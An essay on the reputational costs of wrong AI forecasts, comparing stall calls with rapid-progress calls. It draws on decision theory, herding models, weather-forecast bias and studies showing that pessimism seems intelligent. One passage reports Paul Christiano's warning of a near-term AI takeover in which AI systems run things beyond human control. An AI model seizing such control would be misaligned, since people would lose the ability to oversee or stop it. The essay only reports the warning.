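# What forecasters pay for being wrong about AI progress: skeptical and optimistic calls compared

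## What are the two ways of being wrong about AI progress, and what can each cost?

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would make great advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

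Marcus expected too little of AI, and Hinton expected too much too soon. These two kinds of error may not damage a forecaster's reputation equally. If audiences forgive one more readily, a forecaster who cares about reputation has a reason to lean toward it. That might help explain why confident predictions of a stall keep appearing after earlier ones have failed, though people also make such predictions because they believe them.

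### Stall calls and rapid-progress calls

Most of the recent argument concerns deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI. Deep learning uses large amounts of data to train many-layered neural networks, which are programs built from interconnected nodes. Training adjusts the connections between the nodes. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep learning systems that have learned from text. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

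A stall call is a public prediction that AI progress will stop, slow sharply or fail to reach a named ability. A rapid-progress call is a public prediction that AI will reach a named ability soon. Either becomes a failed call once events show it was wrong. A skeptic is someone known for doubting that current methods will keep improving or will reach human-level ability. Not every skeptic makes stall calls, since someone can think LLMs are a poor route to AGI without predicting what they will fail at or when.

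People tend to argue about what these definitions cover once a call starts to look bad. The technology journalist Casey Newton complained that skeptics, including Marcus, would not admit how much AI had improved. Marcus replied, in an exchange summarized by Predictive Analytics World, that diminishing returns mean slower growth, not a halt. That distinction is fair, and a claim of mild slowing is not a stall call. The milder claim is also much harder to refute, and some listeners will have heard it as a prediction of a stall.

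A confident forecast, whether skeptical or optimistic, is more definite than broad expert assessments are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off near current abilities, slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically.

The word "optimist" can mislead, because in this debate it covers anyone who expects rapid AI progress, including people who dread it. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be running things and that even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Earlier, he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according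 to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton, who shared the stage in Toronto, also had a grim message, as Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*.

The penalty for wrongly predicting rapid progress may also depend on whether the forecaster hoped for it or feared it. Critics can accuse a hopeful forecaster of salesmanship and a fearful one of raising a false alarm, but only the fearful forecaster can reply that the prediction failed because people heeded the warning.

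### Capability, reliability and business success

People often combine different kinds of claims about AI, even though one can be true while another is false. A capability claim is about which tasks an AI system can perform, and how well, under given conditions. A reliability claim is about whether the system performs them consistently. A claim about business success is about customers, revenue and profit. An LLM might prove a hard theorem and then get a routine invoice wrong, and a system that did both perfectly could still lose money for its maker.

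One forecaster can therefore err in both directions at once. Todd reviewed his own forecasts and found that in August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. It reached 94% by September 2026. But his middle estimate for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Groups of forecasters can also err in both directions. In a forecasting tournament with prize money on the website Metaculus, entrants underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

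Keeping the claims apart also stops forecasters from using a correct prediction to excuse a different one that failed. The commentator Ed Zitron has predicted both that LLMs would stop improving and that the AI business would crash. The software engineer Dan Luu, reviewing those forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, became worthless, existing models would keep changing society. A crash would confirm Zitron's business forecast, but his forecast that LLMs would stop improving would still be wrong. The same separation applies to optimistic forecasts. Hinton later said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, which is a narrower claim than the end of a profession.

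### What a failed call can cost, and who collects

The reputational payoff of a call is what its author gains or loses from it in standing, audience, invitations, jobs, money or the regard of peers. Some of this comes immediately, before anyone can know whether the call is right. A striking prediction might attract enough attention when it is made to outweigh much embarrassment later if it fails.

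Ridicule is the easiest penalty to impose because it requires no authority. It can also last. Ten years after Hinton's remark, the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article mentioned it alongside radiologists' salaries of up to $571,000.

A speaker can also lose an audience. Luu thinks many people who hear a string of false statements dismiss the speaker as a crank, while many others stay and defend him. Losing listeners hurts the speaker, but those who stay mind errors less, so his next failed prediction may harm him less than the last one did.

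Employers and funders can do more damage, by taking away a post or a grant. In *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the health of early AI depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. A sponsor who loses faith may cut off a whole laboratory or line of research, including people who promised nothing. The damage is also uneven. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500, during what was supposedly the depth of the first AI winter. Haigh concludes that the 1970s saw no general winter, though he allows that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. He places the real winter after the collapse of the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that applied specialists' knowledge as explicit rules), and in another column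 for Communications of the ACM he describes it as a two-decade slump.

Forecasters can also lose the trust of their peers. This loss is the hardest to observe because it consists largely of what peers don't do, such as send an invitation or read a paper.

Five audiences can penalize forecasters for being wrong. Fellow researchers can judge a forecaster's reasoning as well as the result. Journalists choose whom to quote and can criticize a source in print, as Newton did with the skeptics. Investors put money behind forecasts and presumably care more about revenue than about theorems. The public mostly sees forecasts in headlines and may never learn whether they came true. Online followers choose which forecasters to follow, often because they already agree with them.

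These audiences can hold different opinions of the same person. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had become notorious in the doctor's field for his radiology forecast. The article appeared in the same month that Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics. The prize honoured his work on neural networks, and the judges had no particular reason to consider the forecast, so the award is little evidence that physicists had forgiven him.

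### Why the comparison is hard

We can compare failed predictions of a stall with failed predictions of rapid progress by looking at what happened to the people who made them. The comparison is fair only if the predictions match in confidence, precision and the fame of the forecaster, and such pairs are rare.

Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving, by the end of 2027, an unsolved problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026. He calls his estimate "woefully off", but events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, whereas calling something "pure fantasy" gives it almost no chance. If Marcus lost more standing over mathematics than Todd did, the difference might come entirely from how sure each man sounded, since both expected too little.

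Vagueness is a bigger problem, because a vague forecast may never be proved wrong. Christiano put no number on his "high risk", so an uneventful 2029 would not refute him. Zitron once wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit counted this as a failed prediction because OpenAI had not collapsed. Luu, also a critic of Zitron, checked the original text, noted that the company had raised the money, and did not score the statement because it predicted almost nothing.

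Predictions of rapid AI progress often carry a deadline that anyone can check, because saying something will happen soon leads people to ask when. A prediction that AI will never do something has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can confirm it, though a single event can disprove it.

A famous researcher has more reputation to lose than a beginner, but also more to fall back on when a forecast goes wrong. We can therefore learn little from Hinton's career about what would happen to a doctoral student who made the same prediction with the same confidence.

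Each error has also been more common in some periods than in others. Todd found that in the 18 months before October 2026, almost everyone expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, with the leaders of AI companies the main exception. The founders of the field had mostly expected it to advance faster than it did. Comparing the mockery of skeptics in 2026 with the mockery of enthusiasts in 1975 may therefore show only which side was wrong at the time, not how harshly people treat each kind of mistake.

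Finally, people can punish a forecaster for a wrong call only if they notice it. Someone has to remember the call, find the original words and persuade others that events have contradicted them. Persuading others can be hard. Luu found that when critics cited Zitron's statements that LLMs could not improve further, some of Zitron's defenders denied that he had made them. Skeptical and optimistic errors probably also differ in visibility. A machine that proves a famous theorem makes the news, which may remind people of those who said it could not. When a predicted advance fails to arrive on time, it makes no news unless somebody has kept a note of the deadline. But excitement over a breakthrough could easily crowd out interest in who had denied it was coming. We can't tell by reflection alone which effect is larger.

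### Four candidate answers

Skeptics may lose less credibility than optimists when their forecasts fail. Audiences can mistake caution for rigour, so they may see a wrong prediction of a stall as prudent and a wrong prediction of rapid progress as gullibility or salesmanship. If so, some forecasters will find it safer to predict a stall even when they privately think rapid progress is quite likely. Others will sincerely predict a stall and meet less resistance than optimists do.

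However, optimists may be penalized less than skeptics. Someone who forecast AGI for 2025 and saw it arrive in 2035 could claim to have been right but early. Luu describes futurists who made this claim about things that took two to twenty times longer than they had predicted. Someone who said "never" would seem to have no such excuse, although some of Zitron's admirers insist that he is merely early. If so, people keep predicting a stall despite the penalties, and they must have some other reason, such as honest conviction or the rewards of attention.

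Forecasters may also rarely face consequences for being wrong. Luu leans toward this view, at least about futurists, after finding that people were still repeating a flattering figure for one futurist's accuracy years after it had been refuted. If so, neither skeptical nor optimistic calls would carry much risk, and a forecaster's choice between them would depend on the immediate benefits of each.

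The remaining possibility is that the consequences of a wrong forecast depend on the audience. A failed prediction that AI progress would stall could ruin a forecaster's reputation among engineers at an AI company but do it no harm among followers who dislike the industry, while a failed prediction of rapid progress could do the reverse. If so, an average across all audiences would be nearly useless for explaining what people predict, because forecasters answer mainly to those whose money, invitations or good opinion they depend on.

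## How would unequal penalties change what forecasters say?

Suppose a forecaster has to say in public either that AI will make rapid progress or that it will stall, and suppose she cares only about her reputation. A failed rapid-progress call would cost her *a*, and a failed stall call would cost her *b*, in whatever units measure standing. Privately, she gives rapid progress a probability of *p*. If she predicts it, she will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected loss is *a*(1 − *p*). If she predicts a stall, her expected loss is *bp*. Predicting rapid progress therefore pays only when *a*(1 − *p*) is smaller than *bp*, which rearranges to:

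*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The fraction on the right is her threshold probability, which is how likely she must think rapid progress is before predicting it lowers her expected loss. If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and she predicts whichever outcome she thinks more likely. Economists use the term asymmetric loss when an error in one direction is penalized more than an equal error in the other. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the threshold is 0.8. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 70% likely then expects to lose 1.2 by predicting it and 0.7 by predicting a stall, so she predicts a stall even though she thinks she will probably be wrong.

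These numbers, like the others in the worked examples below, are illustrations, not estimates of the penalties anyone has faced for a forecast about AI.

Only the ratio of the penalties affects the threshold. Penalties of 40 and 10, 4 and 1, or 0.4 and 0.1 all give a threshold of 0.8. So even if forecasters seldom suffer much for their errors, they could still lean toward the error with the smaller penalty. But if both penalties are tiny, a mild preference for saying what they believe would outweigh them.

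### Unnoticed failures and rewards

A forecaster is penalized for a failed call only if somebody notices it, so each penalty has to be multiplied by the chance that somebody does. Suppose the two penalties are equal, but people notice 80% of failed rapid-progress calls and only 20% of failed stall calls. The threshold is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), which is 0.8 again, even though nobody treats optimists more harshly. If the penalties were also 4 for a failed rapid-progress call and 1 for a failed stall call, the threshold would rise to about 0.94. With equal penalties, the lean would reverse if people noticed failed stall calls more often, as they might when a machine proves a theorem that someone had called out of reach. Swapping the 80% and 20% gives a threshold of 0.2, so a forecaster who thinks rapid progress only 30% likely would still predict it.

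Rewards also affect which call a forecaster makes. If the penalties stay at 4 and 1 but a correct rapid-progress call earns a prize of 5, the threshold for predicting rapid progress becomes 4/(4 + 1 + 5), or 0.4. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress slightly less likely than not will then predict it. An equal prize for a correct stall call would raise the threshold to 0.6, but that prize may be hard to collect when the stall call has no deadline.

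The analysis so far assumes that the forecaster must make a call. If she could stay silent without penalty, and calls brought only penalties, silence would be her best choice. Unequal penalties can therefore explain which way forecasters lean, but not why they make calls at all. They need some reward for that, and attention is a likely one because it arrives at once. Suppose any confident call brings attention worth 1 on the day she makes it, and the penalty for being wrong is 4 for a rapid-progress call and 1 for a stall call. A stall call then never loses on average, since its expected penalty cannot exceed 1. A rapid-progress call loses on average unless the probability of rapid progress, *p*, is at least 0.75. A forecaster who has no idea which way AI will go, and so puts *p* at 0.5, gains an average of 0.5 by predicting a stall and loses an average of 1 by predicting rapid progress.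 She could keep making stall calls through a series of failures without a net loss, as long as the attention and the penalty stay the same each time.

### Forecasts that are numbers

Many AI forecasts are scores or dates, so a forecaster can shift her answer slightly instead of switching sides. Suppose the penalty for each point by which she overshoots the outcome is four times the penalty for each point by which she undershoots. Raising her forecast by one point adds 4 to her penalty if the outcome is below it and subtracts 1 if the outcome is above it. Raising it stops being worthwhile when the outcome has a 20% chance of falling below the forecast, because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the 20th percentile of what she believes. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) explain in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* that, in general, the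 best report under penalties of this shape is a quantile, a point with a fixed share of the probability below it.

If a forecaster's penalty for overestimating AI progress is four times her penalty for underestimating it by the same amount, she will report slower progress than she expects. If she thinks an AI system's score on a test is equally likely to land anywhere between 30% and 80%, her middle estimate is 55%, but she reports 40%. The same penalties make her forecasts of dates later. If she thinks an ability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, she announces 16 years instead of 10. Neither report is absurd given her beliefs, but a listener who takes 16 years as her middle estimate will be misled.

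### Biased forecasts and hidden motives

A series of forecasts that were too low does not show that the forecasters feared overshooting, as the same three economists explain in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). They studied 108 participants in a long-running survey of US economic forecasters, each of whom had predicted the growth of national output in at least 20 quarters. Ninety had predicted too little growth on average. The usual test of whether forecasts are rational assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. Twenty-nine participants failed it, when about five would be expected to fail by chance.

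The economists then dropped the assumption that predicting too much growth and predicting too little carry equal penalties. They used their method from *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), which infers the penalties that would make a series of forecasts rational. Most of the apparent irrationality disappeared, and the asymmetry needed was fairly modest. For a typical forecaster, predicting too much growth had to count about one and a half times as heavily as predicting too little.

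This doesn't prove that the forecasters had such penalties. Someone who honestly expects too little growth can leave the same record as someone who expects the right amount but reports less. Poor judgment and unequal penalties can also cancel out, making a forecaster look unbiased. The survey was anonymous, which makes it harder to explain the forecasts by fear of public embarrassment, although Elliott and colleagues think it plausible that participants reported the same forecasts they gave their clients. In a separate survey that listed affiliations, academics' forecasts fitted equal penalties better than forecasts from banking and industry did. This is consistent with employers' costs shaping the forecasts, but the sample contained only six academics.

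The method needs many forecasts from each person, with known outcomes and some record of what the person could have known at the time. Few people have made that many precise AI forecasts. So Todd's finding that almost everyone had recently underestimated AI fits honest error as well as it fits a fear of sounding credulous.

Comparing a forecaster's private and public predictions would provide better evidence. Zucker gives an example from the Covid pandemic in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*. In early February 2020, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published an article warning that it was too soon to reassure people and that deaths could reach the tens of thousands. At about the same time, she was telling her family to plan for quarantine. She later said she had held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. This is only one case, and she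 described it in late March, after events had vindicated her private view. Still, her account is direct testimony, which a table of errors could not provide, that a forecaster softened a prediction of drastic change for fear of how it would sound.

### The wet bias

There is a better record of weather forecasts than of economic or AI forecasts, because weather forecasts are so numerous and their outcomes are soon known. Some forecasters overstate the chance of rain, a habit known as the wet bias. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts, covering 42 places over 14 months. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, and markedly so from April to September. But in forecasts for the next few days, stated chances between 40% and 90% were fairly close to how often it rained.

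A larger, later study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), covers almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private companies, one of them The Weather Channel. Across 116,125 of the channel's forecasts for Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, rain fell 14% of the time when the channel gave a 20% chance, 39% when it gave 60%, and 77% when it gave 100%. The channel overstated the chance of rain less in California and Nevada, where rain fell 46% of the time when it gave 60% and 97% when it gave 100%.

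Asymmetric loss may explain the channel's bias toward rain, since people who get soaked without an umbrella blame the forecaster, while people who carry one for nothing hardly notice. But the motive is no easier to establish here than it was with the economists. Bickel and colleagues attribute the channel's earlier results to its forecasting policies and tools, including a practice of avoiding the figure 50%. The channel also forecast a 0% chance of rain too often, which a broadcaster worried only about soaked viewers would be unlikely to do. In the four Midwestern states, rain fell on 10% of the occasions when the channel gave that forecast, and on 21% when it gave it nine days ahead.

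If the umbrella story is even partly right, weather forecasters face a smaller penalty for a false alarm than for failing to warn of rain. The suspicion is that the reverse holds for AI forecasters. Whether "nothing will happen" is the safe forecast depends on the audience and how much each mistake hurts them.

### Safety in company

The penalties also depend on what other forecasters have said. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." *How does herding behavior affect market stability*, a finance explainer from Acadifi, gives the example of a fund manager who has bad news about a share that her peers all hold. If she sold and the news proved accurate, she would get a little credit, but she could lose her job if the share did well and her peers still held it. In the terms used above, departing from the crowd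 has a high *a* and a small prize.

This favours skeptics only where skepticism is the common view. A timid person would predict a stall among people who mostly expect AI to disappoint, but rapid progress at a company whose staff all expect AGI within a few years, because in each setting that forecast, if wrong, would be a conventional mistake.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) turned the idea into a model of managers who care about their reputations. Some managers have useful private information and others have only noise, and none of them knows which kind they are. Employers judge them by their decisions and the results. If good managers tend to receive the same information, a manager who contradicts a colleague makes both of them look less able, so a manager can rationally copy a colleague and ignore their own information.

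Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this overlap in what good managers know. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it generally doesn't. A small example applies their argument to AI. Everyone starts out thinking a stall is 60% likely, and each forecaster has a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Forecasters speak in turn, and each gains standing if their call proves correct. Ana's evidence points to a stall, so she predicts one. Ben's evidence points to rapid progress, but it exactly cancels Ana's, so he is back at 60% and also predicts a stall. Carla knows Ben would have predicted a stall whatever his evidence was, so she learns nothing from his call. She is therefore in the same position as Ben and predicts a stall too, as does everyone after her.

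None of the forecasters has said anything they think unlikely, yet their hundred agreeing forecasts contain only one person's evidence. An onlooker who judges by the number of forecasts will be far too confident. The forecasters' starting estimate also matters more than it seems to. In this example, one stall call is enough to start a herd, but a herd predicting rapid progress would start only if the first two forecasters predicted it. If everyone had started at 60% for rapid progress, the reverse would be true.

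### Shading toward the crowd or away from it

Reputation can also push forecasters away from the crowd. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two ways of judging forecasters, with nearly opposite results.

Suppose everyone expects an AI system to score 40% on a test. One forecaster has private evidence pointing to 80%, and it is exactly as reliable as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is halfway between, at 60%. Suppose also that listeners want to know how good her information is, and that they assume her forecast is honest. If she says 60%, they will work out that her evidence pointed to 80%. She expects the result to be about 60%, so that evidence will probably look poor in hindsight. She would rather they believed her evidence pointed to 60%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would say 50%, so she says 50% to look well informed,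 which moves her forecast closer to what everyone already expected.

Listeners who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then lose precision instead of being systematically too cautious. In their earlier paper *Professional Advice* (1999), they found that an expert in this position can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its strength. She can persuade people that AI will do better than they expect, but not by how much. (The economist Stephen Morris has modelled a different reason for holding back, the fear of seeming biased.)

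The alternative is a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, such as a newspaper competition that gives the winner a write-up. Forecasters then have a reason to move away from the consensus, because a correct forecast far from it would have fewer rivals than one near it. With the same evidence as before and a very large number of contestants, the forecaster says about 65%, which is further from the crowd than her honest 60%.

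Evidence from finance suggests that forecasters exaggerate rather than err toward caution. In research cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasts above the consensus tend to turn out too high and those below it too low, which is the pattern a contest would produce. They also argue that forecasters who know they are talented have a reason to exaggerate, because able people's honest forecasts vary more. Other studies they cite found that older forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones.

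People who forecast AI probably face pressure both to agree with others and to stand out. A junior researcher whose next job depends on a few senior colleagues has reason to move their forecasts toward those colleagues' views. A commentator who competes for readers is in something closer to a contest, and when most commentators expect rapid progress, someone who predicts a stall has few rivals. Some confident predictions of a stall may therefore be bids for attention rather than cautious attempts to avoid the larger penalty. For the same reason, forecasting imminent AGI would have been attractive when most people thought it was distant.

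### Always saying "no"

Even if no one slants their forecasts, unequal penalties can change which forecasters an audience hears. Scott Alexander describes how in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". One of his characters is a futurist who says no new technology will change anything. The futurist is nearly always right, but Alexander notes that a rock carved with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" would be right just as often.

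Another character, a queen, rules an island with a volcano that has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Some of her experts study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm. Others secretly belong to a cult and always tell her that the volcano is not erupting. She punishes those who raise false alarms, grumbles at those who admit doubt, and promotes the confident cultists. After five hundred years only cultists are left, and then the volcano erupts.

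At those odds, an expert who says "no" every year for 30 years has a 97% chance of retiring with a perfect record, while an honest colleague who raises a few alarms will almost certainly retire with a worse one. The cultists are frauds, but the queen's method would just as readily promote sincere people who believed that volcanoes never erupt. Likewise, an audience that punishes false alarms about AI progress could fill the field with confident skeptics who make stall calls and sincerely believe them.

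Alexander's invented weatherman never predicts hurricanes, and businessmen, journalists and politicians love him for it. When a hurricane kills many people, he calls it an outlier, hints that his critics have suspicious connections and keeps his job. Alexander suggests the penalty might be light because missing something obscure that everyone else missed is less humiliating than getting an easy question wrong. This is the most speculative part of the essay, because a real town might well have sacked the weatherman.

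In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the futurist would not have a superb record. Dramatic changes do happen, and someone who gives each of them almost no chance will do very badly when forecasts are scored. Mowshowitz also doubted that "nothing ever changes" is a usable rule, since its implications for a particular question are often unclear.

Both objections apply to AI. A forecaster who follows a rule that fails once in a thousand years can go a whole career without being wrong. But if there is a one in three chance each year that AI does something the forecaster has ruled out, the chance of getting through five years without a failure is only 13%. At least for tests and named abilities, recent years have looked more like this than like the volcano. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was far too low. "No change" is also ambiguous on a test where scores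 have risen every year. It could mean that the score stays where it is, which is a stall call, or that the trend continues, which is a forecast of further, perhaps rapid, progress.

The essay's argument applies better to large events that happen at most once. Anyone who has answered "no" each year since 2016 when asked whether AI would replace radiologists within the year has been right every time, without needing to know anything about radiology or AI. A forecaster can also build a reputation by correctly doubting such upheavals, then use it to support a claim that AI will never perform some particular task. The earlier record is poor evidence for that claim, because the events it covers change at a different rate from AI's ability to perform particular tasks.

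Punishing false alarms can be reasonable. Mowshowitz defends the weatherman by arguing that cancelled voyages are expensive, and that the town was better off without the available warnings if they were right only 2% of the time. He adds that the calculation is very different for a danger that could kill everyone, such as an unsafe AGI. A government might want to prepare for rapid AI progress even at a 20% chance. If it asks a forecaster whose threshold is 0.8 to predict either rapid progress or a stall, she will say "stall" whether she thinks rapid progress is 5% or 75% likely. Asking for a probability would help only if she had a reason to give her real one. Proper scoring rules are meant to provide that reason by grading forecasts so that an honest probability earns the best expected score.

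## Do skeptical judgments make a speaker seem more intelligent?

Listeners may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, but they form an opinion of the forecaster at once. Writers have long suspected that these quick judgments favor gloomy people. *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill's 1828 observation that people expected a man with "any knowledge of the world" to have "an extremely bad opinion of it". The psychologist Teresa Amabile opened a 1983 paper with a similar claim from Forbes magazine, "Only pessimism sounds profound. Optimism sounds superficial", and tested the idea in experiments.

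If skeptics do sound more intelligent, forecasters who predict that AI progress will stall gain some reputation before anyone can check the prediction. This would favor stall predictions even if audiences punished both kinds of error equally. Suppose a wrong prediction of either kind loses a forecaster 2 points of reputation, and predicting a stall immediately earns her 1 point because it sounds intelligent. If she gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, she expects to lose 2(1 − *p*) points by predicting it and 2*p* − 1 points by predicting a stall. She does better by predicting rapid progress only if *p* is above 0.75. If she also lost the extra point when a stall prediction failed, the threshold would fall to 0.6.

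### Brilliant but cruel

Amabile, who later taught at Harvard Business School, took excerpts from two book reviews by the same critic in an issue of The New York Times. She removed the critic's name, reworded each excerpt to make one favourable and one unfavourable version, and asked 55 students to judge the reviewer. They thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent, and most thought that reviewer was more competent, but they also found the negative reviewer crueler and less warm. Three decades later, in a column by Clive Thompson quoted on the blog The Dish, Amabile said the negative reviewer had seemed smarter "by a lot".

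Rewording the same excerpt is a good way to isolate the effect of the verdict, because the book and most of the content stay the same. Amabile also used excerpts from real positive and negative reviews, which are more natural but may differ in quality as well as tone. According to her abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people*, negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful. So better or more forceful arguments do not fully explain why the negative reviewers seemed more intelligent.

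Amabile explained the result by people's assumptions about what behaviour implies about a person. A reader might assume, for instance, that finding a flaw takes more skill than expressing admiration. She also acknowledged that earlier research had apparently found the opposite, and contrasted its methods with her own. The sample was small, with fifty-five students, and they were judging a stranger's opinion of a book that most of them had presumably never read.

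Critics may sense that harshness impresses people. The year before, Amabile and Glazebrook had published two experiments on how people evaluate others' work. Participants became more critical when the experimenters made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves. Justin Berg, a researcher at Stanford's business school, connects the two papers in his chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020). He argues that insecure people have a "cruelty incentive", because tearing down someone else's idea is an easier way to look clever than having a good idea of one's own.

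The critic may be sincere. In experiments described in The Psychologist, students talked to each other after some were told to make a particular impression, such as seeming smart. Those who tried to seem smart rated their conversation partner as less smart than other students did, but no lower on other traits. Gibson and Poposki, who ran the experiments, think that trying to display a trait makes people compare themselves with whoever they are talking to. In the same way, a panellist who wants to sound clever about AI could come to believe that an enthusiast on the panel is less intelligent.

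### The cynical genius illusion

Stavrova and Ehlebracht studied the related belief that cynics are unusually capable. They defined cynicism as the view that self-interest drives everything people do, including their apparently good deeds.

In the first experiment, 195 Americans read about a cynic, who thought most people would lie or cheat if they could gain by it, and an idealist, who thought people were generally trustworthy. Participants then chose which one would do better at intellectual tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, and at social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. On average, they picked the cynic for 70% of the intellectual tasks and abilities and 6% of the social tasks. Participants who were not cynical themselves made similar choices to those who were.

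The size of the preference depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers described the second person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", a word that can suggest naivety, participants chose the cynic only 56% of the time. In a third experiment, 137 German students saw two people's unlabeled answers to a questionnaire about human nature and chose the more cynical person for 62% of the intellectual tasks. In a fourth, British adults could choose a blend of the two characters. For intellectual tasks, they preferred a mild cynic to an extreme one, choosing a blend that was 56% cynical.

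The researchers then compared people's cynicism with their test performance. Among 9,197 German adults, those who did better on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computing were less cynical on average, with a correlation of −0.25 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Teenagers with higher scores on a reasoning test were also less cynical when they answered questions about human nature one to seven years later. In data on about 190,000 people in 30 countries, literacy and numeracy each had an average correlation with cynicism of about −0.16. These relationships are weak, so many clever people could still be cynical, but they run in the opposite direction from what people expect.

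Able people were more cynical, however, in countries with more corruption and weaker rule of law, while the least able were about equally cynical everywhere. Suspicion of AI forecasts could likewise be sensible when companies are exaggerating and a mistake when progress keeps exceeding expectations. Someone who is always suspicious will look shrewd while companies are exaggerating, and can still look shrewd for some time after progress starts to exceed expectations.

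Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynics keep their reputation partly because nobody sees what they miss. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger avoids being cheated but never finds out whether the stranger was honest. This explanation fits private decisions about AI much better than public predictions that it will stall. A manager who dismisses AI without trying it may never find out what it could have done. But a commentator who predicts a stall can't stop other people from building AI, and if they succeed, anyone can see the mistake.

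### Are harsh judges more accurate?

Listeners who take harshness as a sign of expertise may be right. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, cite evidence that scientists give grant proposals lower scores when they know more about the subject, and note that science trains people to look for flaws. Someone who has noticed this pattern could reasonably guess, with no other information, that the harsher of two reviewers knows more.

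Their own experiments tested how much critical opinions influence reviewers. They recruited 369 reviewers for two real grant competitions run by an American medical school, which had 97 proposals in total. After the reviewers had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them other scores for it, varying whether these were higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and let them revise. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. The researchers also collected comments in the second competition, and found that reviewers who had seen lower scores looked for further weaknesses.

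Reviewing a grant proposal is closer to forecasting than reviewing a book is, because the work hasn't happened yet. But the reviewers were anonymous to one another, so the experiment did not test whether critics gain a reputation for intelligence. It also doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased, because a low score may sometimes deserve more weight when one serious flaw could make a project fail despite its strengths. Still, if AI experts respond the same way when they compare estimates, the most pessimistic member of a group will tend to move the others more than the most optimistic one.

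In Berg's study of the circus business, harsher judges tended to forecast less accurately, which is a reason not to give their views more weight. Berg asked creators of circus acts, and the managers who decide which new acts reach the stage, to predict how audiences would receive new acts. He then showed the acts to a large sample of audience members. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately than managers did. Managers were harsher critics and did no better than ordinary people with no circus expertise. People who liked all the acts more tended to forecast better, especially for the most novel ones.

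Creators, however, thought too highly of their own acts, which should worry anyone who takes this as a defence of AI companies. An AI developer might likewise judge a rival's research well and its own next product poorly. The analogy is loose, since winning over an audience is very different from improving a technology. But the managers were severe and had professional experience, and they still forecast no better than amateurs, so the comparison does at least separate severity from accuracy, which listeners easily confuse.

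### Bad news and flattery

A reputation depends on more than seeming intelligent. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people react to those who deliver bad news they did not cause. In one, participants disliked messengers who told them the disappointing result of a random draw. John and colleagues also found that people who disliked the messenger tended to suspect bad motives, and that the dislike eased when they learned that the messenger meant well.

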